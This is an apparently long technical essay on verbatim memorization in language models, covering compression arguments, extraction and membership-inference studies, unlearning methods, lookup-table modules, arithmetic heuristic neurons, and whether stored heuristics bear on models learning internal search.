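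No published study appears to have measured how extraction varies with both model size and weight decay. Researchers would need to train models of several sizes at several decay settings, including zero, on the same data in the same order. They could plant passages in the data with known numbers of copies, and stop repeating some of them halfway through training. Because decay also changes the relative size of gradient steps, the comparison would need extra runs without decay, with the learning rate adjusted to reproduce that change, as in the experiment by D'Angelo and colleagues.

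If weight decay is a strong pressure, a passage should need many more copies in the training data to become extractable at a decay of 0.1 than at zero, in large models as well as small ones. If the difference is large in small models but disappears in large ones, then larger models memorize more partly because decay stops limiting memorization in them. A small difference at every size would mean that ordinary decay hardly limits verbatim memorization. Extraction tests on the eleven OLMo 2 models that Han and colleagues trained would show the difference at one model size.

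## When storing text word for word is good compression

The shortest description of a dataset with repeated passages normally contains those passages word for word. The second premise of the argument from memorization, that a stored passage is a failure of compression, is therefore usually wrong for text that occurs more than once.

### Counting bits for the model and the data

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a whole training set to a receiver who has neither the text nor the model. The sender can transmit the model first, then the text in a code based on the model's predictions. This is a two-part code, and its total length is

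$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where L(M) is the number of bits that specify the model M, and L(D | M) is the number of bits that specify the data D to someone who already has the model. A very simple model makes L(M) small but predicts badly, so L(D | M) is large. A model that contains the entire text does the reverse. An ideal compressor picks the model with the smallest total.

If a model can predict a 50-token passage only from its general knowledge of language, at 3 bits per token, each occurrence adds 150 bits to L(D | M). Storing the passage takes those 150 bits plus an index that identifies the context where the passage belongs. A 30-bit index can distinguish about a billion contexts, so the entry takes about 180 bits in all. Once the passage is stored, each occurrence adds almost nothing to L(D | M).

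If the passage occurs once, storing it takes 180 bits and saves 150, so an ideal compressor leaves it out. If it occurs twice, storing it saves 300 bits, and with 100 copies it saves 15,000. Even if each occurrence needed another 20 bits to signal that the passage was starting, storing it and signalling two occurrences would take 220 bits, still fewer than the 300 saved. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 180-bit entry would take up 50 parameters.

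Ordinary file compression works the same way. Programs that make ZIP files replace a repeated string with a short reference to an earlier copy, so keeping that copy is part of how they save space.

Web text is very repetitive. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word advertisement for wedding designs that occurs 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. If the advertisement is about 80 tokens long, encoding every copy at 3 bits per token would take some 15 million bits, while storing the text once would take about 270.

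A model of fixed size may not have room for every repeated passage, so it may leave out a passage with three copies to make room for something more useful. A larger model has room for passages with fewer copies. Even an ideal compressor would therefore store more text word for word as its size limit rose, and the added text would have fewer and fewer copies.

### How many copies a model needs

Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models on passages with between 2 and 900 copies in the training data. Passages with only a few copies were rarely extractable, and each doubling of the number of copies raised the extractable share by about the same number of percentage points. An ideal compressor with unlimited room would store a passage word for word once it had two copies, so by that standard these models stored too little repeated text.

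The strict test somewhat overstates the shortfall because a common prefix can have several continuations in the training data. In one experiment, 15.8 percent of the outputs for passages with 100 copies matched the expected continuation, but 32.6 percent appeared somewhere in the training set.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of duplication by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated strings of 50 or more tokens. Each model generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9 percent of the generated tokens belonged to a 50-token sequence copied from the training set, compared with 0.19 percent for the version without near-duplicate documents and 0.14 percent for the version without repeated strings.

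All the models did about equally well on unseen text with no near-duplicate in the training data, but the models trained on deduplicated data did worse on unseen text that had one. We would expect this from the two-part code, since storing a passage shortens the code for copies of that passage and does little for other text.

Deduplication reduced memorization but did not eliminate it. Carlini and colleagues tested the same models and found that, among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained without repeated strings had memorized 1.2 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the model trained on the original. For sequences with more than about 100 copies, deduplication made no difference, probably because the filter had missed slightly altered versions.

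These studies relied on duplicates already in the data, and text that recurs often may also be easier to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with a weight decay of 0.1, and inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed existing matches from the rest of the data, so the counts are accurate.

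One of their tests checks whether a model's loss shows which passages it was trained on. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen passage that the researchers left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the scores for passages from little-read books, in models trained on 500 billion tokens. The last column is a control, an 8-billion-parameter model trained without the inserted passages.

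| Copies inserted | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion, no insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.73 | above 0.99 | 0.54 |
| 256 | above 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The larger model reached 0.73 with 16 copies and the smaller one with 64. An eightfold increase in size had about the same effect as a fourfold increase in copies, at least at this point on the curve. This fits the idea that larger models have room to store text that is repeated less often.

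A model needs to see more copies of a passage to recite it than to show a detectable drop in loss on it. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages inserted four times than on unseen ones. But it was no better at continuing the inserted passages exactly for 100 tokens than unseen ones until they had been inserted 16 times.

Memorization also depended on the size of the training set. On nearly all the tests, it rose more slowly with the number of copies when the training set was 500 billion tokens than when it was 100 billion. An ideal compressor with limited room would behave this way, because more text has to fit in the same space. If its room were unlimited, the size of the training set wouldn't matter, because storing a passage that appears 16 times saves the same number of bits however much other text there is. By the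 rough method used earlier for Llama 3 8B, the smaller training set held more than 10 times what an 8-billion-parameter model can store, and the larger one more than 50 times. But the copies were also five times further apart in the larger set, which gave the model longer to forget each one, so the result alone doesn't establish that lack of room was the cause.

Exact repetition makes exact storage worthwhile. If a fact recurs in many different wordings, a good compressor would store the fact and use its general model of language for the wording. Wei and colleagues trained a second set of models on paraphrased biographies instead of identical copies. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases picked out that person's details more accurately than the one trained on identical copies, at least at high repetition counts.

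### When accurate prediction requires storage

The two-part code covers only the training data. A model also has to predict new data, and researchers have proved that for some tasks this requires storing examples that occurred only once.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers classification, where a learner must label each example correctly. The examples come from many subpopulations, such as the different species and poses in photographs of birds. Some subpopulations are common, but a long tail are rare. Feldman assumes the learner doesn't know in advance how frequent each one is, and often cannot infer the label of a rare one from the rest of the data.

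Suppose a subpopulation contributes exactly one of the n training examples. It may have a frequency of around 1/n, in which case it will probably come up again and its label is worth remembering. Or it may be so rare that it will practically never recur. One example is not enough to tell these cases apart, so a learner that wants to keep the useful labels has to keep the useless ones as well. Feldman proves that each such label the learner gets wrong adds, on average, at least

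$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

to its error on new data. Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and τ₁ is its expected frequency given that it appeared exactly once.

For example, suppose there are 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations, and the ith most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner errs about 15 percent of the time, and a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

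In later experiments on image datasets, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang removed examples whose labels a network had memorized, and networks trained without those examples were significantly less accurate. But one of ten equally likely labels takes only 3.3 bits to encode, while the 50-token passage above takes 150. The argument is a good reason for a language model to remember a rare fact after one exposure, but it gives no reason to remember the exact sentence in which the fact appeared.

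Brown, Bun and colleagues extend the argument from labels to whole examples in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020). One of their tasks is a simplified version of next-token prediction. Each subpopulation has its own random string of d bits. A training example gives the name of the subpopulation and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, and the label is the next bit. A test example may stop at a different point. If the training data contain only one example from that subpopulation, the learner can predict the next bit reliably only if that bit was part of the example and the learner stored it. Any of the bits in the example could be tested, so the learner has to store nearly all of them.

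For a single subpopulation without noise, any learner whose error is within ε of the best possible must retain at least

$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\big(1 - h(2\varepsilon)\big)$$

bits of its example on average, where h(p) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability p. With d = 1,000, an example contains about 500 bits on average. A learner within one percentage point of the best possible error must retain at least 430 of them.

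A second task shows why the stored information can include irrelevant detail. Each example is a long string in which the subpopulation fixes a few bits and the rest are random, and the learner must identify a new string's subpopulation. After seeing only one string from a subpopulation, the learner cannot tell the fixed bits from the random ones. Brown and colleagues prove that an accurate learner must retain a constant fraction of all the bits in the training set, including many that are irrelevant. With more examples from each subpopulation, the learner could work out which bits matter, and a far smaller model would be enough.

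On tasks like these, pressure toward short descriptions would make a model less accurate, because a model's description length limits how much it can retain about its training data. Brown and colleagues make this point about methods that compress models. Their proofs hold for any learning algorithm, but they assume that many subpopulations appear exactly once and that each is independent of the others. The researchers call independence a significant simplification for natural language, although they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* finds it unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

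Some text resembles the random strings. After training on a speech once, a model may later have to predict a quotation from any part of it, and general knowledge of English is not enough to supply the exact words. But the wording of most prose is partly predictable, and nobody will quote it. The theorems therefore show that accurate prediction can require verbatim storage, but not that this is true for most of the text that language models recite. They also concern how much information a model holds, not whether anyone can extract it.

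### Passages that occur only once

Repeated text is poor evidence about compression pressure, because a model would store it whether the pressure was strong or weak. A better test is a passage that appears only once in the data of a model trained for a single epoch. After the model has trained on the passage, there is no later copy that remembering it would help the model predict. If the passage can still be extracted at the end of training, compression pressure did not remove it.

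Single-pass training is common enough for this test to be practical. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that one pass over the training data had become standard practice. Researchers still need to check for repeats. GPT-3's developers, for example, deliberately repeated high-quality parts of their data.

The test can provide evidence against strong compression pressure but not for it. A passage that can't be extracted may never have been stored, because a single training step usually changes the weights too little to store it. An extractable passage can also be weaker evidence against strong pressure than it seems, because a quotation or a slightly different version may have appeared elsewhere in the data, or because remembering part of the passage may have helped the model with related text, as in Feldman's argument.

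No published study seems to have separately counted, for models of different sizes, the extractable passages that occurred exactly once in the training data. The closest measure is Prashanth and colleagues' recollection category, which covers memorized sequences that have at most five copies and follow no simple template. This category grew from 4.5 percent of memorized sequences in the smallest Pythia model to 11.3 percent in the largest.

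Recollection's share of the total growth also depends on how much the total grew. Counts by Biderman and colleagues for closely related Pythia models suggest a factor of about 4.9. At that rate, for every 100 sequences the smallest model memorized, the largest memorized 490. About 4.5 of the 100 and 56 of the 490 were recollected, so recollection accounts for about 51 of the 390 additional sequences, or about 13 percent. If the total had only doubled, the share would be about 18 percent.

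So roughly seven-eighths of the growth is text with many copies or a simple template, which provides little evidence about compression pressure. Not all of the remaining eighth is useful evidence either, because it includes passages with two to five copies, which an ideal compressor with enough room would store word for word, and some passages with templates too complicated for the researchers' filter to catch.

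However, the amount of rarely duplicated text memorized grew much faster than the rest, about twelvefold by the same estimate. The argument from memorization should rest on this part of the size trend. Such text also made up a growing share of what the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized over most of its training. If training were steadily clearing out rare passages, we might expect their share to fall. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* offers one explanation, which is that other updates mostly don't affect the memorization of such passages.

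More sensitive measurements also find some traces of text after a model has seen it once. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates how much training on a batch improved Pythia's performance on that same batch, immediately and later on. The 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting effect. Where an effect lasted, it stopped shrinking after about 25,000 steps. Weak compression pressure would explain that, but Pythia's weight decay was only a tenth of the usual setting.

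Wei and colleagues trained their models with the usual setting. In the 8-billion-parameter model, their most effective method for detecting training data scored 0.57 on biographies inserted once and 0.58 on test questions inserted once. It scored 0.51 and 0.52 in the 1-billion-parameter model, and 0.50 and 0.51 in an 8-billion-parameter model trained without the insertions. A single exposure therefore seems to leave a slightly stronger trace in the larger model, but one far too weak for the model to recite the text. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, reports that similar methods barely beat guessing on the Pythia models, partly because those models saw most of their data only about once.

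### Gradient descent is not an ideal compressor

The two-part code shows that strong compression pressure is compatible with storing repeated text, but it doesn't show that language models are under such pressure. Gradient descent does not minimize a two-part code, because the training loss corresponds to L(D | M) and has no term for L(M). A model under no pressure toward short descriptions would also learn the wedding advertisement, because each of the 61,036 copies would push its weights toward reproducing it.

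Differences in learning speed can produce results that look like compression. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes research by Saxe and Sodhani on networks that can solve a problem in several ways. The solution that leads to the fastest learning tends to dominate. It is often one that many examples share, because shared solutions receive more frequent and consistent updates. A passage that appears many times in the training data has the same advantage over one that appears once. Training can therefore favour both general rules and repeated text without any preference for short descriptions.

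The two accounts differ on whether the order of the training data matters. An ideal compressor encodes the whole dataset at once, so it doesn't matter where the copies are. Wei and colleagues trained versions of their 1-billion-parameter model with the inserted texts confined to one part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained with the copies spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest lasting effect when copies were evenly spread, so it's uncertain which timing has the most effect, but timing mattered in both studies. For texts with 256 copies, memorization rose while the copies were arriving and declined once they stopped. A compressor for the whole training set would have kept those texts, because storing a text that appears 256 times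 saves the same number of bits wherever the copies are.

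## How stored text and general skill share one network

The fourth premise of the argument from memorization is that what holds for stored text also holds for stored heuristics. This is more plausible if a network stores both in the same way. Extraction tests can't show whether it does, because they measure only a model's output.

In one simple picture of memorization, a model stores passages in weights separate from those responsible for grammar, reasoning and other general skills. In another, it rebuilds each passage from features that it uses for all text, and stores only the details that its general knowledge of language does not supply. Researchers should be able to delete a passage without harming anything else if the first picture is right, but deletion should damage general skills if the second is. In the second picture, a recited passage would also take up less of the weights than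 its length suggests, which would make it weaker evidence against compression pressure.

### Recall that relies on general language ability

The main early evidence for the second picture comes from the Pythia experiments in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. Huang and colleagues trained models on inserted passages and trained a control copy of each model without them. The control copy shows what the model would have written if it had never seen the passages.

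In the 160-million-parameter model, the control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the passages the other copy had memorized. Predictable text was also easier to memorize. In all but one comparison, the models memorized longer stretches of ordinary passages than of the same passages with their tokens shuffled.

For the tokens that the control could not predict, the researchers copied internal states from the memorizing model into the control and checked whether the control then produced the memorized token. They did this in three ways for each layer. They copied the layer's output, which includes whatever the memorizing model's weights contributed, or only its input, which the control's own weights then processed, or neither. If the success rates are p_out, p_in and p_none, the share of the layer's effect that the control's weights can reproduce is

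$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}.$$

With success rates of 35, 25 and 10 percent, for example, R would be 60 percent. R was above 50 percent in most layers, even though the control had never been trained on the passages. In a few lower layers it was only about 30 percent, so those layers probably hold more of the passage-specific information. The copied states could make the control produce one or two memorized tokens but almost never four, which suggests that no single state carries the whole passage.

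General ability also explains many cases in which a model seems to have memorized something after one exposure. In a sample of memorized sequences from Pythia 6.9B, 6 percent were rare in the training data. When researchers read these, they found that 54 percent followed a template whose variable part was usually in the prompt, 21 percent were small variants of other texts, 17 percent were counting or repeating patterns, and 8 percent combined common pieces. When they inserted new passages into the model's training once each, the model could reproduce an average of only about 12 tokens from each, even at its peak.

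Huang and colleagues then tested three methods for making a model unlearn a passage. They applied each method to passages that GPT-Neo 125M could recite, then tested the model with the original prompts and with variations that were longer, shorter or had words replaced with similar ones. After two of the methods, which retrain some or all of the weights, the model still recited 22 percent of the passages in full from the original prompts and 56 percent from the varied ones. The third method, which removes neurons, held up better against the varied prompts but often left the model repeating itself. The researchers concluded that memorized text is so intertwined with general ability that removing it without damage will be very difficult.

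A later experiment suggests that the difficulty depends on the text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times. In a second dataset, they attached random strings of tokens to 100 stories and repeated those instead. They then located and switched off the neurons involved. This removed the random strings with little damage to the model, but removing the ordinary stories did more harm. Random strings therefore appear to be stored more separately from general skill than natural text is.

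Ghosal and colleagues also proved that gradient descent favors the shared arrangement in a simplified setting, a two-layer linear network that can store an example using either its general features or separate ones. The proof relies on gradient descent's known bias toward solutions with a small weight norm. Reusing existing features increases the norm less than building new ones, so the entanglement of text with general skill may itself result from a mild pressure toward efficiency. If so, a model can store a passage efficiently even when it stores it word for word.

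But a network can be trained to keep stored text separate from general skill. Ghosal and colleagues gave each repeated sequence its own set of neurons, which were active only when the model trained on that sequence. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, switching these neurons off after training closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen text. The models still predicted new text as well as normally trained ones. Models generalized worse under a cruder method, which let repeated text change only certain neurons and other text change only the rest.

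### Separating recitation from reasoning

Recitation now looks easier to remove than previously thought. Removing a tiny share of the weights can stop Pythia models from reciting chosen passages, and a method from the interpretability company Goodfire suppresses recitation much more broadly. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works.

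The curvature of the loss measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, the curvature is high in some directions because a small change to the weights spoils exact recall, but these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose that 1,000 passages each have a private direction with a curvature of 100, and all of them share one direction with a curvature of 1. Averaged over all the passages, each private direction has a curvature of only 0.1, while the shared one still has a curvature of 1. Directions that serve general mechanisms therefore have a higher average curvature than directions that serve single passages, which look flat.

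To estimate the average curvature for a weight matrix W, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the inputs a to the matrix and the gradients g at its output. They computed the matrices

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top],$$

and used their eigenvectors, v_j for A and u_i for G, to split W into components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

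The estimated curvature of each component is the product of its two eigenvalues. The edit keeps enough of the most curved components to account for 60 percent of the total curvature and sets the rest to zero. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers. The method doesn't need a list of passages to forget, although they used some memorized passages to choose the layers.

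The model recited 99.9 percent of a set of training passages exactly before the edit and 3.4 percent afterwards. For historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the layers, the rate fell to 16.1 percent. A competing method that trains on examples of text to forget cut the rate to 6 percent on the training passages but only to 60 percent on the quotations. The edit was also more robust than the methods Huang and colleagues had tested, although varying the prompt still raised the average length of the recited stretch from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

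Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106 percent |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93 to 99 percent |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74 to 86 percent |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66 to 74 percent |
| Recitation | 3 to 16 percent |

Accuracy fell less on common facts than on rare ones. It hardly changed for questions about a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent for questions about the chief executives of companies. The damage to arithmetic could also be narrow. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, but gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220 instead of 260.

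The separation is partial. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which adds about a quarter of a bit of loss per token. The part of the weights used for recitation is also used for rare facts and arithmetic, so it is not a dedicated store of text.

This overlap gives the fourth premise some support, since it puts recited text and some narrow skills at the same end of a scale. However, the scale measures how widely the model uses a direction in the weights across the training text, not whether it is storing or computing something. A precise algorithm that few texts need would look just as flat as recited text. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that arithmetic might depend on this kind of sophisticated structure rather than on memorized patterns.

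They also applied the method to image classifiers trained with 10 percent random labels. It cut the share of false labels the network reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 percent and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. When weight decay was stronger, the parts of the weights used for memorized and ordinary images were typically more distinct. Weight decay may therefore affect where a network stores memorized examples as well as how many it keeps.

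### Models with built-in lookup tables

Developers have recently given language models a lookup table, which lets researchers test whether recall and computation interfere with each other. An ordinary transformer has no lookup operation. For example, it takes about six layers to work out that the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to a particular person.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a lookup module from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and ignores differences such as capitalization. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each short phrase into row numbers in a large table of learned vectors. Different phrases can land on the same row, so the module uses eight hashes for each phrase length and joins the results into one vector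 e. It then decides how much of this vector to use by comparing it with the model's current internal state h, which reflects the wider context:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)^\top\, \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here W_K is a learned matrix, d is the length of h, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the stored vector doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero and the vector contributes little.

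Cheng and colleagues added Engram to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, leaving many parameters idle. They kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, and varied how they divided the idle parameters between experts and the table. The loss followed a U-shaped curve. In models with about 10 billion parameters, it was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 with about a fifth of the idle parameters in the table. Even with only 40 percent of the idle parameters left for experts, the models did about as well as with experts alone, but below that share the lost computation outweighed the added memory.

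They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on 262 billion tokens. One used 72 experts in each layer, and the other used 55 and put the freed 5.7 billion parameters into a table.

| Test | Experts only | With lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
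| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |

Surprisingly, scores on the two tests of pure fact recall improved less than scores on the reasoning tests. Yet the model stored many of its facts in the table. When the researchers switched the table off, scores on factual tests fell to 29 to 44 percent of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 percent. The model had never trained without the table, so these drops may exaggerate how much it relied on the table.

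The gains suggest that recall had been competing with reasoning mainly for processing steps. Both models had the same number of parameters, so the table did not add capacity overall, but it did save the early layers some work. The internal states at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the other model, which leaves more layers for whatever comes after recognizing names and phrases. Engram also raised accuracy at finding several items in a long text from 84 to 97 percent, even when the two models had reached the same loss before long-text training. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to freeing attention from processing local phrases.

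Storage space also seems to have been scarce. In another experiment, the rest of the model stayed fixed while the table grew from about 260,000 to 10 million slots, and the loss kept falling. This fits the earlier evidence that rare and common tasks compete for space in small networks.

In *L3*, Tseng and De Sa (2026) tested a simpler lookup layer. The current token selects a set of up to 512 learned vectors, and the model's internal state determines how to combine them. They chose the size of each set using LZW, a file compression method, to find recurring sequences in the training text. Tokens that end many common sequences get more vectors, so the word "then" gets 512 and the fragment "orm" gets one. This allocation improved on an ordinary model by roughly twice as much as giving every token the same number of vectors did.

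Adding two lookup layers to a model with 1.5 billion active parameters raised its average score on five reasoning and common-sense tests from 51.9 to 53.8. A mixture-of-experts model with similar computation and total size scored 52.8. The comparison may overstate the benefit of the lookup layers, because training was short and a smaller mixture-of-experts model did slightly worse than the ordinary one. As with Engram, the model's intermediate predictions moved sharply toward the final answer right after each lookup, which suggests that the layers supply information the model would otherwise have to recompute.

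*Lngram* (2026) added a related memory to models with about 2 billion parameters and found gains mainly on tests of knowledge and common sense, rather than reasoning. *FactorEngram* (2026) improved on Engram in models with about 1 billion parameters by building the stored phrases from a shared dictionary of components, so even a lookup table can benefit from compression. *NGM* (2026) lists LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among other models that already use the idea.

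These tables hold vectors for short phrases, not whole passages, and none of the studies measured whether the tables change how much text a model recites. The studies do show that lookup and general computation can help each other, so a model that stores more can also reason better. Cheng and colleagues also exempted the table from weight decay, which could otherwise shrink the vectors for rare phrases.

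### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Arithmetic is the best-studied skill that a language model could have compressed into a short procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* examined four models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how the probabilities of the answers to the two problems changed.

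In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers to arithmetic problems. One of these neurons is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If a second neuron did the same for results that end in 8, and a third for results between 140 and 165, then 158 would be the only number whose score all three raised.

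The researchers sorted 91 percent of the important neurons by the type of rule they followed, such as rules about ranges, remainders or digit patterns. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums the rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and did less harm to other sums. The model still solved many of the affected sums because other rules also favoured the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons of several types that applied to the same sum.

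They also followed Pythia 6.9B through training, from the first saved version that was good at arithmetic. The final set of rules built up gradually, and in earlier versions it already accounted for most of the rule-based neurons' performance. They found no stage at which the rules replaced a different mechanism or were replaced by one. This differs from grokking, where a general procedure replaces stored answers.

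This is direct evidence about stored heuristics, which extraction studies cannot provide. It also shows that stored heuristics apply more widely than stored text. A rule about results between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of sums, many of which the model has probably never seen, while a stored paragraph mostly helps with that paragraph.

By a rough calculation, Llama 3 8B could save little space by compressing its arithmetic. About 500,000 additions have operands and a sum of at most 1,000, and each answer takes about 10 bits. At 0.8 bits per parameter, Song and Ye's estimate for random answers to sums, a complete table would need about 6 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the model. The 3,200 neurons important for addition have about 39 million weights in total. These neurons probably respond to other text too, so not all the weights are used for arithmetic, but the model's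 rules for addition are not obviously more compact than the table.

A program for adding numbers is far shorter than either. Training therefore seems to have kept a long mechanism when a short one exists, which is more direct evidence against strong pressure toward short descriptions than a recited novel is. But the shortest program may not be the easiest for a network to run. These models read most numbers as single tokens, so they would have to split them into digits and then carry, all within a fixed number of layers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* notes that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

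In a follow-up study, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the rules depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. Keeping only these neurons in the later feed-forward layers preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run fixed more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication.

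The repair result is weaker evidence than it appears because these neurons help write the answer, so copying their activity partly copies the answer. The neurons' roles were also only partly stable. In the largest model, an average of 31 percent of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, although the categories overlapped substantially. Still, the model seems to use the same neurons for many ways of posing a problem, so they are not tied to the wording of particular training texts.

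Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for different digit positions. It also lists a proposal by Kantamneni and Tegmark that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. That would be a single compact procedure, but neurons that read off its result could still respond to ranges and remainders, so they might look like separate rules.

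## From stored text to search or heuristics

A model can contain both stored text, which is content, and a search procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. The amount of text it stores may therefore be a poor guide to how it makes decisions. This is an objection to the fourth premise of the argument from memorization, which puts stored text and stored heuristics in the same category. The argument's conclusion that training hardly favours search depends on that premise.

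### A chess program with an opening book

Many chess programs use both lookup and search. Their opening book is a table of known positions with a good reply to each. When a position is not in the book, the program runs a tree search. It generates legal moves, plays them forward several turns, scores the resulting positions and picks the move with the best outcome.

In one common file format for chess opening books, each entry takes 16 bytes, so a book with a million entries takes 16 megabytes. If the search code takes 100 kilobytes, stored moves make up more than 99 percent of the program's description. Yet in most games the program chooses more moves by searching than by looking them up in the book. Given ten times as much disk space, a developer might install a book ten times as large and leave the search code unchanged, so the program would reproduce far more opening theory but search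 the same way.

Storage can also replace search. Chess endgame tables give the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces, so a program that reaches such a position can look up its move. The tables for up to seven pieces take about 18 terabytes. A larger disk would let a program look up moves in positions with more pieces, but each additional piece multiplies the size of the tables by roughly a hundred.

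A language model might use stored heuristics to make decisions that a search could make, much as a chess program uses endgame tables. Reciting a novel is not evidence that a model does this, because no search could have worked out the novel's wording.

### The best case for the inference

The inference from text to heuristics looks better as an argument about how many bits the model saves for each bit it stores. By the earlier estimate, storing a 50-token passage that occurs twice saves about 1.7 times as many bits as it takes up. A rule that takes up 10,000 bits and saves a tenth of a bit on each of a million tokens would save ten times as many bits as it takes up. A model with room for the passage should therefore have room for the rule, and for a great many others that each help in only a few situations. The narrow arithmetic rules in Llama 3 8B show that models do store rules of this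 kind.

Gradient descent may also find the rules before it finds a search procedure. Each rule lowers the loss by itself, while a search procedure helps little until the network can generate candidates, evaluate them and pick one. Once the rules work well, adding a search procedure can lower the loss only slightly. A strong preference for short descriptions could still make training replace the rules later, but a model that keeps rarely useful text doesn't seem to be trained under such a preference.

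This is a good argument that large models will store many heuristics, but a weaker one that those heuristics will prevent them from learning search. If a model can work out the best move in a position, a rule that recommends the same move no longer lowers the loss, and training can put the rule's parameters to other uses. Memorized text, such as the wording of a novel, can't become redundant in this way.

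Stored text therefore shows what training does when no shorter alternative exists, but the premise needs evidence from cases where one does. That evidence is mixed. Networks that grok modular addition replace their stored answers with a general rule, but researchers who followed arithmetic in Pythia found no such replacement.

### Search on a fixed computing budget

Ivan Vendrov, who wrote the 2022 post objecting that search takes too much computation, reached a similar conclusion without using memorization. Vendrov argues that gradient descent does not select for inner search, and starts from how programmers work. Because their time is expensive and computers are cheap, programmers look for the shortest program that solves a problem. With no limit on computation, that program is usually an explicit search with a simple objective. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list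 at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting procedure, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for a list of ten items.

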